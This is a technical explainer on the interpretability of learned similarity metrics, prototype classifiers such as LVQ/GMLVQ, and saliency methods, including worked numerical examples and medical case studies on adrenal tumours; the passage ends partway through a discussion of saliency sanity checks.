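# Interpretability of learned similarity metrics and prototype-based classifiers

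## What are learned similarity metrics and prototype classifiers, and what does it mean to explain them?

A learned similarity metric is a function, fitted to data, that scores how alike two inputs are. A prototype-based classifier assigns an input to a class by comparing it with prototypes, which are stored vectors that represent typical examples. This comparison requires a similarity measure, which modern systems usually also learn from data. Both methods can present a matching photograph or typical case with their output as an apparent explanation. But the match depends on a single number that a deep network computes from the pixels through many layers, and the matching example doesn't show which features of the two images made that number high.

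The word "metric" is used loosely here. A mathematical metric must obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Many of these systems use squared distance, which breaks that rule. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4.

### Comparing inputs by geometry

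Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, because shifting a photograph slightly changes many of them. A network therefore first turns each input into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Suppose three images have the two-number embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3). Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. It is 5 between a and b and about 1.41 between a and c, so c is the closer match for a.

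The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It gives 18 + 32 = 50 for a and b but only 24 for a and c, so now b is the better match. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is also higher for b, at 50/(5 × 10) = 1 against 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96 for c. Because the best match depends on the measure, an explanation of a score has to start from the measure the model uses. If the network scales every embedding to length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, and all of these measures rank matches in the same order.

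### Learning the metric from pairs and triplets

The usual training set-up is a Siamese network: two copies of one network, with the same weights, each of which embeds one member of a pair. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, trained such a network with a contrastive loss. Write D for the distance between the two embeddings, and let Y be 0 for a pair labelled alike and 1 for a pair labelled unlike. The loss for one pair is

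L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

Training lowers this quantity. The first term pulls similar pairs together, and the second pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they are at least a margin m from each other. Without the second term the network could reach a loss of zero by giving every input the same embedding.

The labels on the training pairs determine which inputs a learned metric treats as similar. Hadsell and colleagues showed this with handwritten 4s and 9s shifted sideways by 3 or 6 pixels. When they labelled pairs as similar by pixel distance, the embeddings formed five clusters, one for each horizontal position. When they added pairs that labelled each digit as similar to its own shifted copies, a digit's position no longer affected its embedding.

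A triplet loss works with relative distances. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, took an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person and a photograph n of somebody else, and minimised the sum over many such triplets of

L = max(0, D(a, p)² − D(a, n)² + α)

With their margin α of 0.2, squared distances of 0.5 to the same person and 0.6 to the stranger give a loss of 0.1, because the stranger is only 0.1 further away. Schroff and colleagues preferred this loss because the contrastive one draws all photographs of a person towards a single point, whereas theirs only requires strangers to be further away by the margin. They did not test the two losses against each other.

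FaceNet represents a face as a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. To verify whether two photographs show the same person, it then needs only a threshold on the squared distance between their vectors. In Schroff and colleagues' example pairs, a threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, separated the matches from the rest. The system reached 99.63% accuracy on a standard face benchmark. Learned metrics suit faces because the categories are very numerous, not all of them are known at training time, and each has few examples, as Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun explained in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. Image retrieval, which ranks a collection by similarity to a query image, uses the same kind of metric.

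### Classifying by the nearest prototype

The simplest classifier that uses a metric is k-nearest neighbours, which keeps the labelled training examples and gives a new input the most common class among the k closest. A nearest-prototype classifier instead keeps a short list of labelled vectors, at least one per class, and gives the input the class of the closest vector. *Asymmetric Learning Vector Quantization for Efficient Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2017) calls this list a "codebook". Searching the codebook takes fewer comparisons than searching all the training examples. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, gives a second advantage: an input's nearest neighbours may be poor representatives of their class, so pointing to them explains little.

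The nearest-neighbour and nearest-prototype rules can disagree. Suppose class A has embeddings at 0, 2 and 10 on a line, class B has embeddings at 6, 7 and 8, and each class's prototype is its average, so 4 for A and 7 for B. A new input at 9.5 is classified as A by its nearest neighbour, the A at 10, but as B by its nearest prototype. A nearest neighbour is always a real training example that can be shown to explain the decision. The prototype at 4 is not the embedding of any training example, and there may be no image to show for it. Prototypes can sit anywhere in the space, as *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) points out. Learning vector quantisation, one of the oldest prototype methods, uses the training data to adjust their positions in small steps.

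Averages are also used in few-shot classification, where a model must handle new classes after seeing only a few examples. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, embedded the examples, took the mean of each class as its prototype, and turned squared distances to the prototypes into class probabilities. With five new classes and five examples of each, their network classified 68.2% of small photographs correctly. Earlier matching networks, which weigh individual examples much as nearest-neighbour methods do, reached 51.1% in their basic form. Squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine similarity. Snell and colleagues conjectured that this was because the mean is the best single representative of a group under squared Euclidean distance but not under cosine similarity.

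In their model, the squared distance between an embedding z and a prototype c expands to z·z − 2c·z + c·c. The z·z term is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. This leaves a linear score, 2c·z − c·c, in which the contribution of each coordinate of z can be calculated. In the example above, B scores 84 and A scores 60. The last step of such a classifier is therefore transparent, but the network that produced z is still obscure.

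### Convolutional networks and what one location depends on

For images, that network has usually been a convolutional one. It slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Each layer outputs a feature map, a grid with one vector for each location, which the next layer takes as input. Some layers also shrink the grid. One version of FaceNet turns a colour image of 220 × 220 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors with 256 numbers each. Its final layers merge the 49 locations into the 128-number embedding, so no entry of the embedding belongs to a particular place in the image. Part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet compare prototypes of image parts with single locations of the feature map, before the locations are merged.

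The receptive field of a location is the set of input pixels that can influence it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that these pixels have very uneven influence. In a stack of four one-dimensional convolutional layers, each with a kernel of two equal weights, five input pixels can reach the output, by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths respectively. The central pixel therefore has six times as much influence as either outermost pixel. With more layers, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the depth, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the depth.

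In a network for labelling street scenes, the full receptive field measured 505 × 505 pixels. The effective receptive field, the part with appreciable influence, was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. A disc 150 pixels across covers about 7% of the full field. In another network from the same study, the full field was 74 × 74 pixels, larger than the 32 × 32 image itself. A vector's location in the grid therefore does not reliably show which pixels influenced it.

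### One score, one classification or the whole metric

A user may want to know why two particular images received a high similarity score. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, pointed out that explanation methods made for classifiers do not apply directly here, because the score depends on both images and a new partner can change what matters in the first. If two garments match because both have an unusual button, hiding the button in one photograph lowers the score, but hiding it in both may leave the score high. Marking a region may also not explain enough. If a necklace matches a ring because of its colour, marking the necklace is correct but nearly useless, so Plummer and colleagues paired the marked region with an attribute such as "golden".

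A classification needs a different explanation because it depends on how the input's distances to the prototypes compare. An input can be far from every prototype and still receive the class of the nearest one. High similarity to that prototype therefore doesn't explain the classification without showing why the nearest prototype of another class was farther away.

Explaining the metric as a whole means identifying which properties matter across all pairs. Plummer and colleagues computed a single ranking of attributes for an entire embedding. A property can rank high overall and still have no effect on a particular match.

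### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Explanations can also be either post hoc or built in. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, classify most saliency maps as post hoc. A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels given the most weight by an attribution method, which divides a model's output among its inputs. Prototype classifiers have a built-in explanation because comparing the input with a prototype is a step in their computation.

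A built-in explanation can still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that claims of built-in interpretability need to be verified by the same tests as any post hoc method. They distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Researchers often confuse the two.

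Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment shows why user studies cannot measure faithfulness. A fictional system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. Conversely, a doctor would find a heat map centred on a text label in the corner of a scan absurd, but it might describe the model perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and called for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgement.

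### The deletion test

The true reasons for a network's output are not known, so tests of faithfulness usually change the input and measure the effect on the output. The best known, the deletion test, masks the few pixels ranked highest by the heat map, runs the model again, and repeats with more pixels masked. If the highlighted pixels mattered, the model's score falls early, so a lower average score over all steps is better. The insertion test instead starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

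The same procedure can be applied to similarity scores. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) applies it to scans of handwriting. It whitens the marked strokes of a retrieved page and tracks the page's cosine similarity to the query. The map has to do better than random deletion. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) applies the procedure to the similarity between an image and a prototype.

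The test has a weakness. Masked images look unlike the training data, so a score may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because the evidence is gone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of clean photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first network's accuracy fell largely because the damaged images were unfamiliar to it.

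Their remedy is to retrain after each deletion, but this produces a different model from the one being explained. In a prototype classifier, it would also change the prototypes being explained. Deleting only a small share of the pixels is a precaution that takes less computation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) stops at 15%.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 15 attribution methods on one network and found that their ranking in the deletion test also depended on the filling, the value that replaces the deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so the best map ranks pixels by that product. Adding random noise shifts the output in proportion to the weight alone,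 so the best map ranks them by weight. None of the existing fillings they tried both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Their own filling, which they optimised for the model under test, improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

The effect can hide real differences between methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven kinds of heat map on a classifier of breast scans. With black filling, the best method had an average score of 0.346, against 0.355 for random deletion. Their model was a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, so they could also leave patches out of the computation. The gap then widened to 0.336 against 0.512. This evidence comes from a single model with 57% accuracy, and patches can't be left out this way in an ordinary convolutional network, because its kernels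 need a number at every pixel.

Even with better masking, researchers would still have to decide what to test for. Deletion checks whether the marked pixels are necessary, while another test keeps only those pixels and checks whether they are sufficient. If either of two logos is enough for a high score, a map that marks just one of them fails the deletion test but passes the other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common criteria of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argued that the intended use has to justify the choice of criterion. A developer who wants to stop a metric from depending on logos has to find both, so the deletion test is the right one for that purpose.

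## Can the weights of a linear metric be read as feature importance?

The simplest learned metrics do not need deletion tests because they compare the input features directly, without a network. Each prototype is a list of values for those features. If the inputs are blood-test results, a prototype is a set of typical results and the metric is a table of weights that fits on a page. Researchers commonly use these weights to rank the features by importance. The ranking only partly describes the model, and it can mislead about the data when features are correlated.

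### From fixed to learned distances

Teuvo Kohonen introduced learning vector quantisation (LVQ) in 1986. His basic rule takes one training example at a time and finds the nearest prototype. It moves that prototype a little towards the example if their classes agree, and a little away if they differ. The rule works, but it does not minimise any stated quantity. Sato and Yamada supplied one in the 1990s with generalised LVQ. For each example, let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Training minimises

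E = Σ Φ( (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻) )

where the sum runs over the training examples and Φ is an increasing function, often just Φ(z) = z. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the model classifies the example correctly. With d⁺ = 1 and d⁻ = 3 it is −0.5.

Both methods used ordinary squared Euclidean distance, which counts every feature equally. Bojer, Hammer and colleagues (2001), in *Relevance determination in learning vector quantization*, gave each feature a weight and let training adjust it. For an input x and a prototype w, the distance becomes

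d = λ₁(x₁ − w₁)² + λ₂(x₂ − w₂)² + …

Each feature now contributes one term, and the terms add up to the distance. *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization* (Mohammadi, Babai and Wilkinson, 2024) calls such a model interpretable because a user can inspect the typical values in each prototype and the weight on each feature.

However, separate weights miss features that matter only in combination, as Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020) point out in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*. For example, a disease might disturb the ratio of two hormones while leaving the average level of each unchanged. A weight on either hormone alone would then do little to separate patients from healthy people.

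### The relevance matrix

Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009), in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, replaced the list of weights with a full matrix. Their method, generalised matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), keeps the cost function above and uses the distance

d = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ

Here x − w is the list of differences between the input and the prototype. The diagonal entries of Λ weight the squared difference in each feature, and the off-diagonal entries weight the product of the differences in two features. Training adjusts Ω together with the prototypes. Because Λ equals ΩᵀΩ, the distance is the squared length of Ω(x − w), so it cannot be negative. GMLVQ therefore amounts to transforming the data linearly with Ω and then measuring squared Euclidean distance.

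The squared Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, has the same form. Its Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Computing this Λ requires no class labels, whereas GMLVQ fits Λ to separate labelled classes.

After each training step, the algorithm rescales Λ so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. This multiplies every distance by the same constant, so the nearest prototype stays the same, and it makes the weights of different models comparable. Users then take each feature's diagonal entry as its relevance, meaning its share of the total importance.

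The weights can be read as feature importance only if the features share a common scale. If a data set records height in centimetres instead of metres, every difference in height becomes 100 times larger, and a weight 10,000 times smaller produces the same distance. Height would then look almost irrelevant, although the model had not changed. Lövdal and Biehl (2024), in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, therefore treat the diagonal entries as relevances only when all features have the same magnitude. They first convert each feature to z-scores by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

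### What the diagonal leaves out

Suppose two features are on the same scale and training produces Ω = (0.6, 0.8). The diagonal entries of Λ are 0.36 and 0.64, which make both features look relevant. Both off-diagonal entries are 0.48. If an input differs from a prototype by (1, −0.75), the diagonal terms contribute 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.5625 = 0.72, and the off-diagonal terms contribute 2 × 0.48 × 1 × (−0.75) = −0.72. The distance is zero, although the input differs from the prototype in both features. If the second difference were +0.75 instead, the distance would be 1.44.

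The diagonal also doesn't show the signs of the entries of Ω. The metric with Ω = (0.6, −0.8) has the same relevances, 0.36 and 0.64, but it gives 1.44 for the first input and zero for the second. Two models with identical relevance charts can therefore match entirely different inputs to a prototype. An accurate explanation has to include the off-diagonal entries. Dot products between deep network embeddings also split into pairwise terms like these.

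For explaining a classification, a signed weight for each feature is more useful than the diagonal of Λ. Suppose two classes have one prototype each, a and b. Subtracting an input x's squared distance to a from its squared distance to b leaves 2(a − b)ᵀΛx plus a constant, because the terms quadratic in x cancel, as they do in prototypical networks. The coefficients of x are the feature weights. With Ω = (0.6, 0.8) and a − b = (1, 0), they are 0.72 and 0.96. The second feature has the larger influence on the decision even though both prototypes have the same value for it, so the prototypes alone don't show which feature matters more.

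This cancellation requires one matrix for the whole model. Ghosh and colleagues also describe local versions, in which each class or prototype has its own matrix. These can show which features matter for a particular class and produce curved boundaries between classes. But the quadratic terms no longer cancel, so a feature's effect on the decision depends on the values of the input.

The prototypes also need careful interpretation. In the example, adding (1, −0.75) to a prototype changes none of its distances, so many different lists of feature values define exactly the same classifier, and the list that training produces need not look like a typical case. Ghosh and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when one class is much rarer than the other. Examples of the common class then repel the rare class's prototype more often than its own examples attract it, and it may end up far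 from all the data.

### Several weightings for the same data

When features are correlated, models with different relevances can compute the same distances, which is a problem even for a user who reads the whole matrix. Suppose feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, in the inputs and in the prototypes. Every difference between an input and a prototype then has the form (t, t), and the distance is (1.4t)² = 1.96t² with either Ω = (0.6, 0.8) or Ω = (0.8, 0.6). The two models agree on every input, but the relevances of features 1 and 2 are 0.36 and 0.64 in the first model and 0.64 and 0.36 in the second.

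With Ω = (1, 0), every distance is t². All distances shrink by the same factor, so the classifications stay the same, as does the training loss, which depends only on ratios of distances. Feature 2 now has a relevance of zero, although it carries as much information as feature 1. We cannot determine which weighting is right from more data of the same kind. The choice matters only if the two features later stop varying together, for instance because one of two measuring instruments fails.

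Real features are seldom exact copies, but training can still discard useful ones. In *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010) trained classifiers to detect diabetes from eight measurements of 768 women. The version with a separate weight for each feature quickly came to rely on blood glucose concentration alone. That is medically sensible, but the other seven measurements may still have been informative. Schneider and colleagues attributed this reliance on one feature to the cost function, which rewards a wider gap between d⁺ and d⁻ even for examples already classified correctly. Training can therefore remove a feature that makes a small but real contribution. In some of their experiments, error rose on both training and test data as features were removed, so the problem was not ordinary overfitting.

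To fix this, they added a penalty that grows without limit as the weight on any direction in the data approaches zero. On the diabetes data, a small penalty slightly reduced the error on held-out cases, to 23.4% with a full matrix. Stronger penalties made the weights more equal.

Riedel, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization in Relevance Learning Vector Quantization Using l1-Norms*, addressed the opposite problem, that relevance learning often leaves small weights on a large share of the wavelength bands in spectral data. They classified five types of coffee from the light that samples reflected in 200 bands, and reached 83.96% accuracy. They added a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushed many of them towards zero.

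Because one penalty spreads relevance over many features and the other concentrates it on a few, the number of features that appear to matter depends partly on the choice of penalty. A relevance chart therefore means little unless the paper also reports the penalty and its strength.

### Iterated relevance matrix analysis

Lövdal and Biehl developed iterated relevance matrix analysis (IRMA) to find the information that a trained model has left unused. Any relevance matrix breaks down into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own weight. After training on two classes, a single direction v usually has almost all the weight. IRMA records v and then trains a second model without it. After every training step, the algorithm replaces Ω with Ω(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, which makes the distance insensitive to differences along v. A third model is trained without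 the main directions of the first two, and so on.

The procedure stops when a new model does little better than guessing. Lövdal and Biehl measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, which is 0.5 for random guessing between two classes.

The first test of the method used artificial data with four features, two of them pure noise. Feature 2 separated the two classes almost perfectly, and feature 1 separated them less well. The first model had a balanced accuracy of about 0.99. Its main direction had a component of 0.98 for feature 2 and only 0.18 for feature 1. Relevances are the squares of these components, so feature 1 received about 0.03 and looked negligible. The second model relied mainly on feature 1 and reached 0.68 on test data. The third reached 0.51, close to chance, so the procedure found both informative features and no false ones.

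The figure of 0.68 still understates how useful feature 1 is. From the means and variances that Lövdal and Biehl used, a classifier with feature 1 alone should be right about 76% of the time. The second model did worse because the direction it could not use included a small contribution from feature 1. Its accuracy therefore reflects only the information left after removing the first direction, which can be less than the feature provides by itself.

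The real data came from the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which describes cells from 569 breast masses, 357 benign and 212 malignant, with 30 features. The second model was almost as accurate as the first, although it could not use the first model's direction at all. Its most important features, 4 and 14, each had a relevance above 0.1 but had looked irrelevant in the first model. In the third model, feature 21 dominated. Accuracy then declined gradually, to 0.84 in the fifth model and 0.56 in the fifteenth.

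Only two features had a relevance of at least 0.02 in all of the first four models, and five were below 0.02 in all four. Whether the other 23 features counted as relevant depended on the model. The second direction mostly repeated what the first contained. Lövdal and Biehl trained a simple classifier with three prototypes per class on the directions IRMA found, and its balanced accuracy was 0.965, compared with 0.962 on the directions from a single GMLVQ model. IRMA barely improved the predictions, so its main benefit here was a better description of the features.

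A similar pattern appeared with seven classes of image region, such as sky, grass and brick. The first two models reached 0.89 and 0.81, and the feature that dominated the second had seemed irrelevant in the first. This evidence is weaker because the directions that Lövdal and Biehl removed held only about 89% of the first model's weight, so the second model could still use some of the same information.

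IRMA does not produce one final ranking of features. Its models differ in accuracy and have prototypes in different places, and Lövdal and Biehl left open how to combine their relevances. They also had no formal rule for when to stop iterating. The method removes linear directions, so it could miss a feature that is useful only through a nonlinear relationship. Within these limits, it shows which features in the data other models could have used, which no single relevance matrix can show. Retraining is appropriate for this purpose, although it is a drawback in tests of faithfulness.

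### Steroid profiles of adrenal tumours

Adrenal tumours are common and mostly benign, but a few are carcinomas that surgeons need to remove early. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy* (2011), Arlt, Biehl and colleagues trained GMLVQ to tell the two apart using the levels of 32 steroids in urine from 102 patients with benign adenomas and 45 with carcinomas. To put the steroids on one scale, they took logarithms and expressed each value in standard deviations from the average of 88 healthy people. They then trained 1,000 models on random selections of 90% of the patients and averaged the relevance matrices.

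Three of the 32 steroids were especially relevant. The most relevant, THS, is a breakdown product of a substance that the body normally converts into the hormone cortisol. Its high level in carcinomas suggests that these tumours lack the enzyme for the last step of that conversion. With all 32 steroids, the classifier correctly identified 90% of carcinomas and 90% of adenomas. With only nine, both figures were 88%. Two standard statistical methods failed or performed poorly with all 32 steroids, but did almost as well as GMLVQ when they used the three or nine that it had selected.

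This is good evidence that the selected steroids are informative, since other kinds of model could use them too. It does not show that the other 23 are uninformative, because a steroid can be dispensable when another one carries the same information, as in the example of the copied feature. Averaging over 1,000 models shows how much the relevances vary with the choice of patients, but it does not remove a bias that all the models share. IRMA could test for such a bias by looking for accurate models among the neglected directions. *Accurate non-invasive diagnosis and staging of non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* reports that GMLVQ likewise lost no diagnostic performance when its inputs were cut from 32 steroids to 10.

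The review *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* raises another objection, that the tumour study included carcinomas that had already spread. These made up 36 of the 45 carcinomas and are not the hard cases in practice. Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) answered this objection in *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas* with a much larger test on 2,017 newly diagnosed patients, 98 of whom had carcinomas. Their new GMLVQ model, which used 15 steroids and was trained on 139 earlier patients, rated 83 of the carcinomas and 157 of the 1,919 other tumours as high risk.

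Only 34.6% of the patients with a high-risk result had a carcinoma, although this was better than the 19.7% for tumour size alone. Among patients whose tumour size and scan were also suspicious, the proportion rose to 76.4%. These results support the model's predictions on new patients but do not test its relevances, because a model with different weights might have predicted equally well.

### Comparing relevances between populations

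A steroid may matter in one group of patients but not another. Canducci, Abdi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for finding such differences in *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations*. They train many classifiers for the same task in each population and collect each classifier's list of feature relevances. They then train another classifier to predict which population each list came from. This classifier's own relevances indicate the features whose importance differs most between the populations.

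In a simulation, four features separated the classes in one population and four others in the second. The first-stage classifiers performed poorly when the classes overlapped heavily, but the second stage still recovered roughly all eight features. Canducci and colleagues then studied 1,240 patients with benign adrenal tumours, in two groups with different degrees of cortisol excess. In each group, they trained 100 classifiers to recognise a health condition from 17 steroids. The condition was hard to recognise in either group, yet the second stage separated the two sets of relevances. The steroids it selected fit current knowledge of how the body makes these hormones.

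The simulation is stronger evidence than the patient study because each simulated classifier was trained on a fresh sample, whereas the 100 classifiers for a patient group were trained on repeated samples of the same people. Chance features of that group of people can make the classifiers' relevances similar, and a second classifier could then separate the groups even if the populations did not differ. Splitting a single group at random and testing whether the method also separates the halves would be one way to check for this. The method can also miss a real difference, because relevances have no sign. If a high level of a steroid indicates the condition in one group and a low level indicates it in the other, the steroid's relevance may be identical in both.

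### Checking a model and describing the data

Anyone who has Λ and the prototypes can recompute every distance by hand, so the explanation of a linear metric can be exact. A feature with a relevance of exactly zero affects no distance, because each diagonal entry of Λ is the sum of the squares in one column of Ω and is zero only if the whole column is zero. A hospital can therefore check this one number to confirm that a classifier makes no direct use of a patient's sex. It cannot conclude that sex has no influence on the results, because some steroid levels differ between men and women and may carry the same information.

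Answering questions about the data requires more than one model. A laboratory that wants to measure fewer steroids can retrain without some of them and compare the accuracy, as Arlt and colleagues did. A researcher who wants to know which steroids a disease affects has to look for other accurate models that use different features. When features are correlated, there may be several such models, each described exactly by its own relevance matrix.

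## What do heat maps and feature visualisation show about a convolutional network?

A weight in a linear model has the same effect whatever the input, but in a convolutional network the effect of one pixel depends on the others, because changing a pixel can switch units inside the network on or off. Heat maps therefore explain one output for one image at a time. Feature visualisation searches for an image that shows what a unit responds to in general. Researchers developed both methods on ordinary classifiers, which compute a score S(x) for each class from an image x and choose the class with the highest score.

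### Sensitivity and contribution

Close to any one image, the network behaves almost like a linear model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of this local model as a heat map. The weights form the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The saliency of pixel i is

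M_i = |∂S/∂x_i|

and for a colour image it is the largest of the three channels' values. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if someone altered them slightly.

That differs from how much each pixel contributed to the score. If S = x₁ + 5x₂ and the input is (10, 1), the score is more sensitive to x₂, but x₁ contributes 10 of the 15 points. Gradient × input measures contribution by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a black pixel always gets a contribution of zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

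Both methods also fail when a score has levelled off. Suppose S = min(x, 1) and x = 2. The feature has raised the score from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real one:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

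In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole score. The pixels' integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the two scores, S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

### Noise in the gradients

Gradient maps of deep networks look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. They changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference and the network's answer stayed the same, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

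M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the improvement only by eye, comparing the maps of 200 images, because nobody knew the correct maps. They acknowledged that the speckle might be accurate if the network does rely on scattered pixels. SmoothGrad also adds noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces this noise to noisy copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range, and estimates its share at up to about 12.6%.

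### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Class activation mapping (CAM) works with the final feature map instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each channel of this map over all locations and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If A_k(u) is the value of channel k at location u and w_k is the class's weight for that channel, the contribution of each location is

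M(u) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u)

and the score is the average of M over the grid, apart from any constant term. CAM therefore shows exactly how much each location adds to the score. With two channels, weights of 1 and −1, and channel values of (4, 1) at one location and (0, 3) at another, the map is 3 and −3 and the score is 0.

CAM needs this architecture. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) removed the restriction in *Grad-CAM* by replacing w_k with the average gradient of the score with respect to channel k. Grad-CAM then sets negative values to zero. In the example, this removes the −3, so the map shows a bright spot but not the equally strong evidence against the class.

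Zhou and colleagues' network located objects with a top-five error of 37.1%, although it was trained only on class labels. A network trained on object locations had an error of 34.2%, and Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps had an error of 46.4% in an earlier competition. The marked regions therefore tend to lie on the object, but localisation error does not measure how faithful the maps are to the classifier, which may rely on the background.

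The other weakness of these maps is their low resolution. A grid of perhaps 7 × 7 values is stretched over the whole image, although each value's receptive field extends far beyond the pixels beneath it. Nguyen and colleagues describe later versions, such as Layer-CAM, that add finer detail from earlier layers.

### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

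R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) R_j

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ij is the weight from i to j. Suppose two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed an output neuron through weights 3 and −2. The score is 6 − 2 = 4. The first neuron receives 6/4 of the score, which is 6, and the second receives −2/4 of it, which is −2. These shares still add up to 4, and the procedure continues to the layer below.

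If a network uses ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs) and has no constant terms, this rule gives the same map as gradient × input, so users often prefer variants. One variant, LRP-γ, multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance among the neurons. With γ = 1, the contributions in the example become 12 and −2, and the neurons receive 4.8 and −0.8. A later extension, BiLRP, traces similarity scores back to pairs of input features.

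The variants lack a property of gradients that *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) calls implementation invariance, which requires two networks with identical outputs to have identical maps. If we replace the first neuron with two copies of itself, with weights 5 and −2, the score is still 4, but the two copies together receive 4.57 instead of 4.8. This difference is not useful to someone who only wants to know how the output depends on the pixels.

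### Occlusion

A more direct method is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this to find the parts of a scene that mattered for a classification. The importance of a patch P is

R(P) = S(x) − S(x with P covered)

This measures an actual change in the model's output. It is slow because 2,500 patch positions require 2,500 runs of the model, while a gradient requires one backward pass. Like the deletion test, it has problems with unfamiliar images and duplicated evidence.

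### Maps that survive randomised weights

Guided back-propagation produces some of the sharpest heat maps. It computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a sharp map may reveal little about the network. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers in 17 stages, from the top layer down, and recomputed the maps after each stage. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a different map once the weights are randomised.

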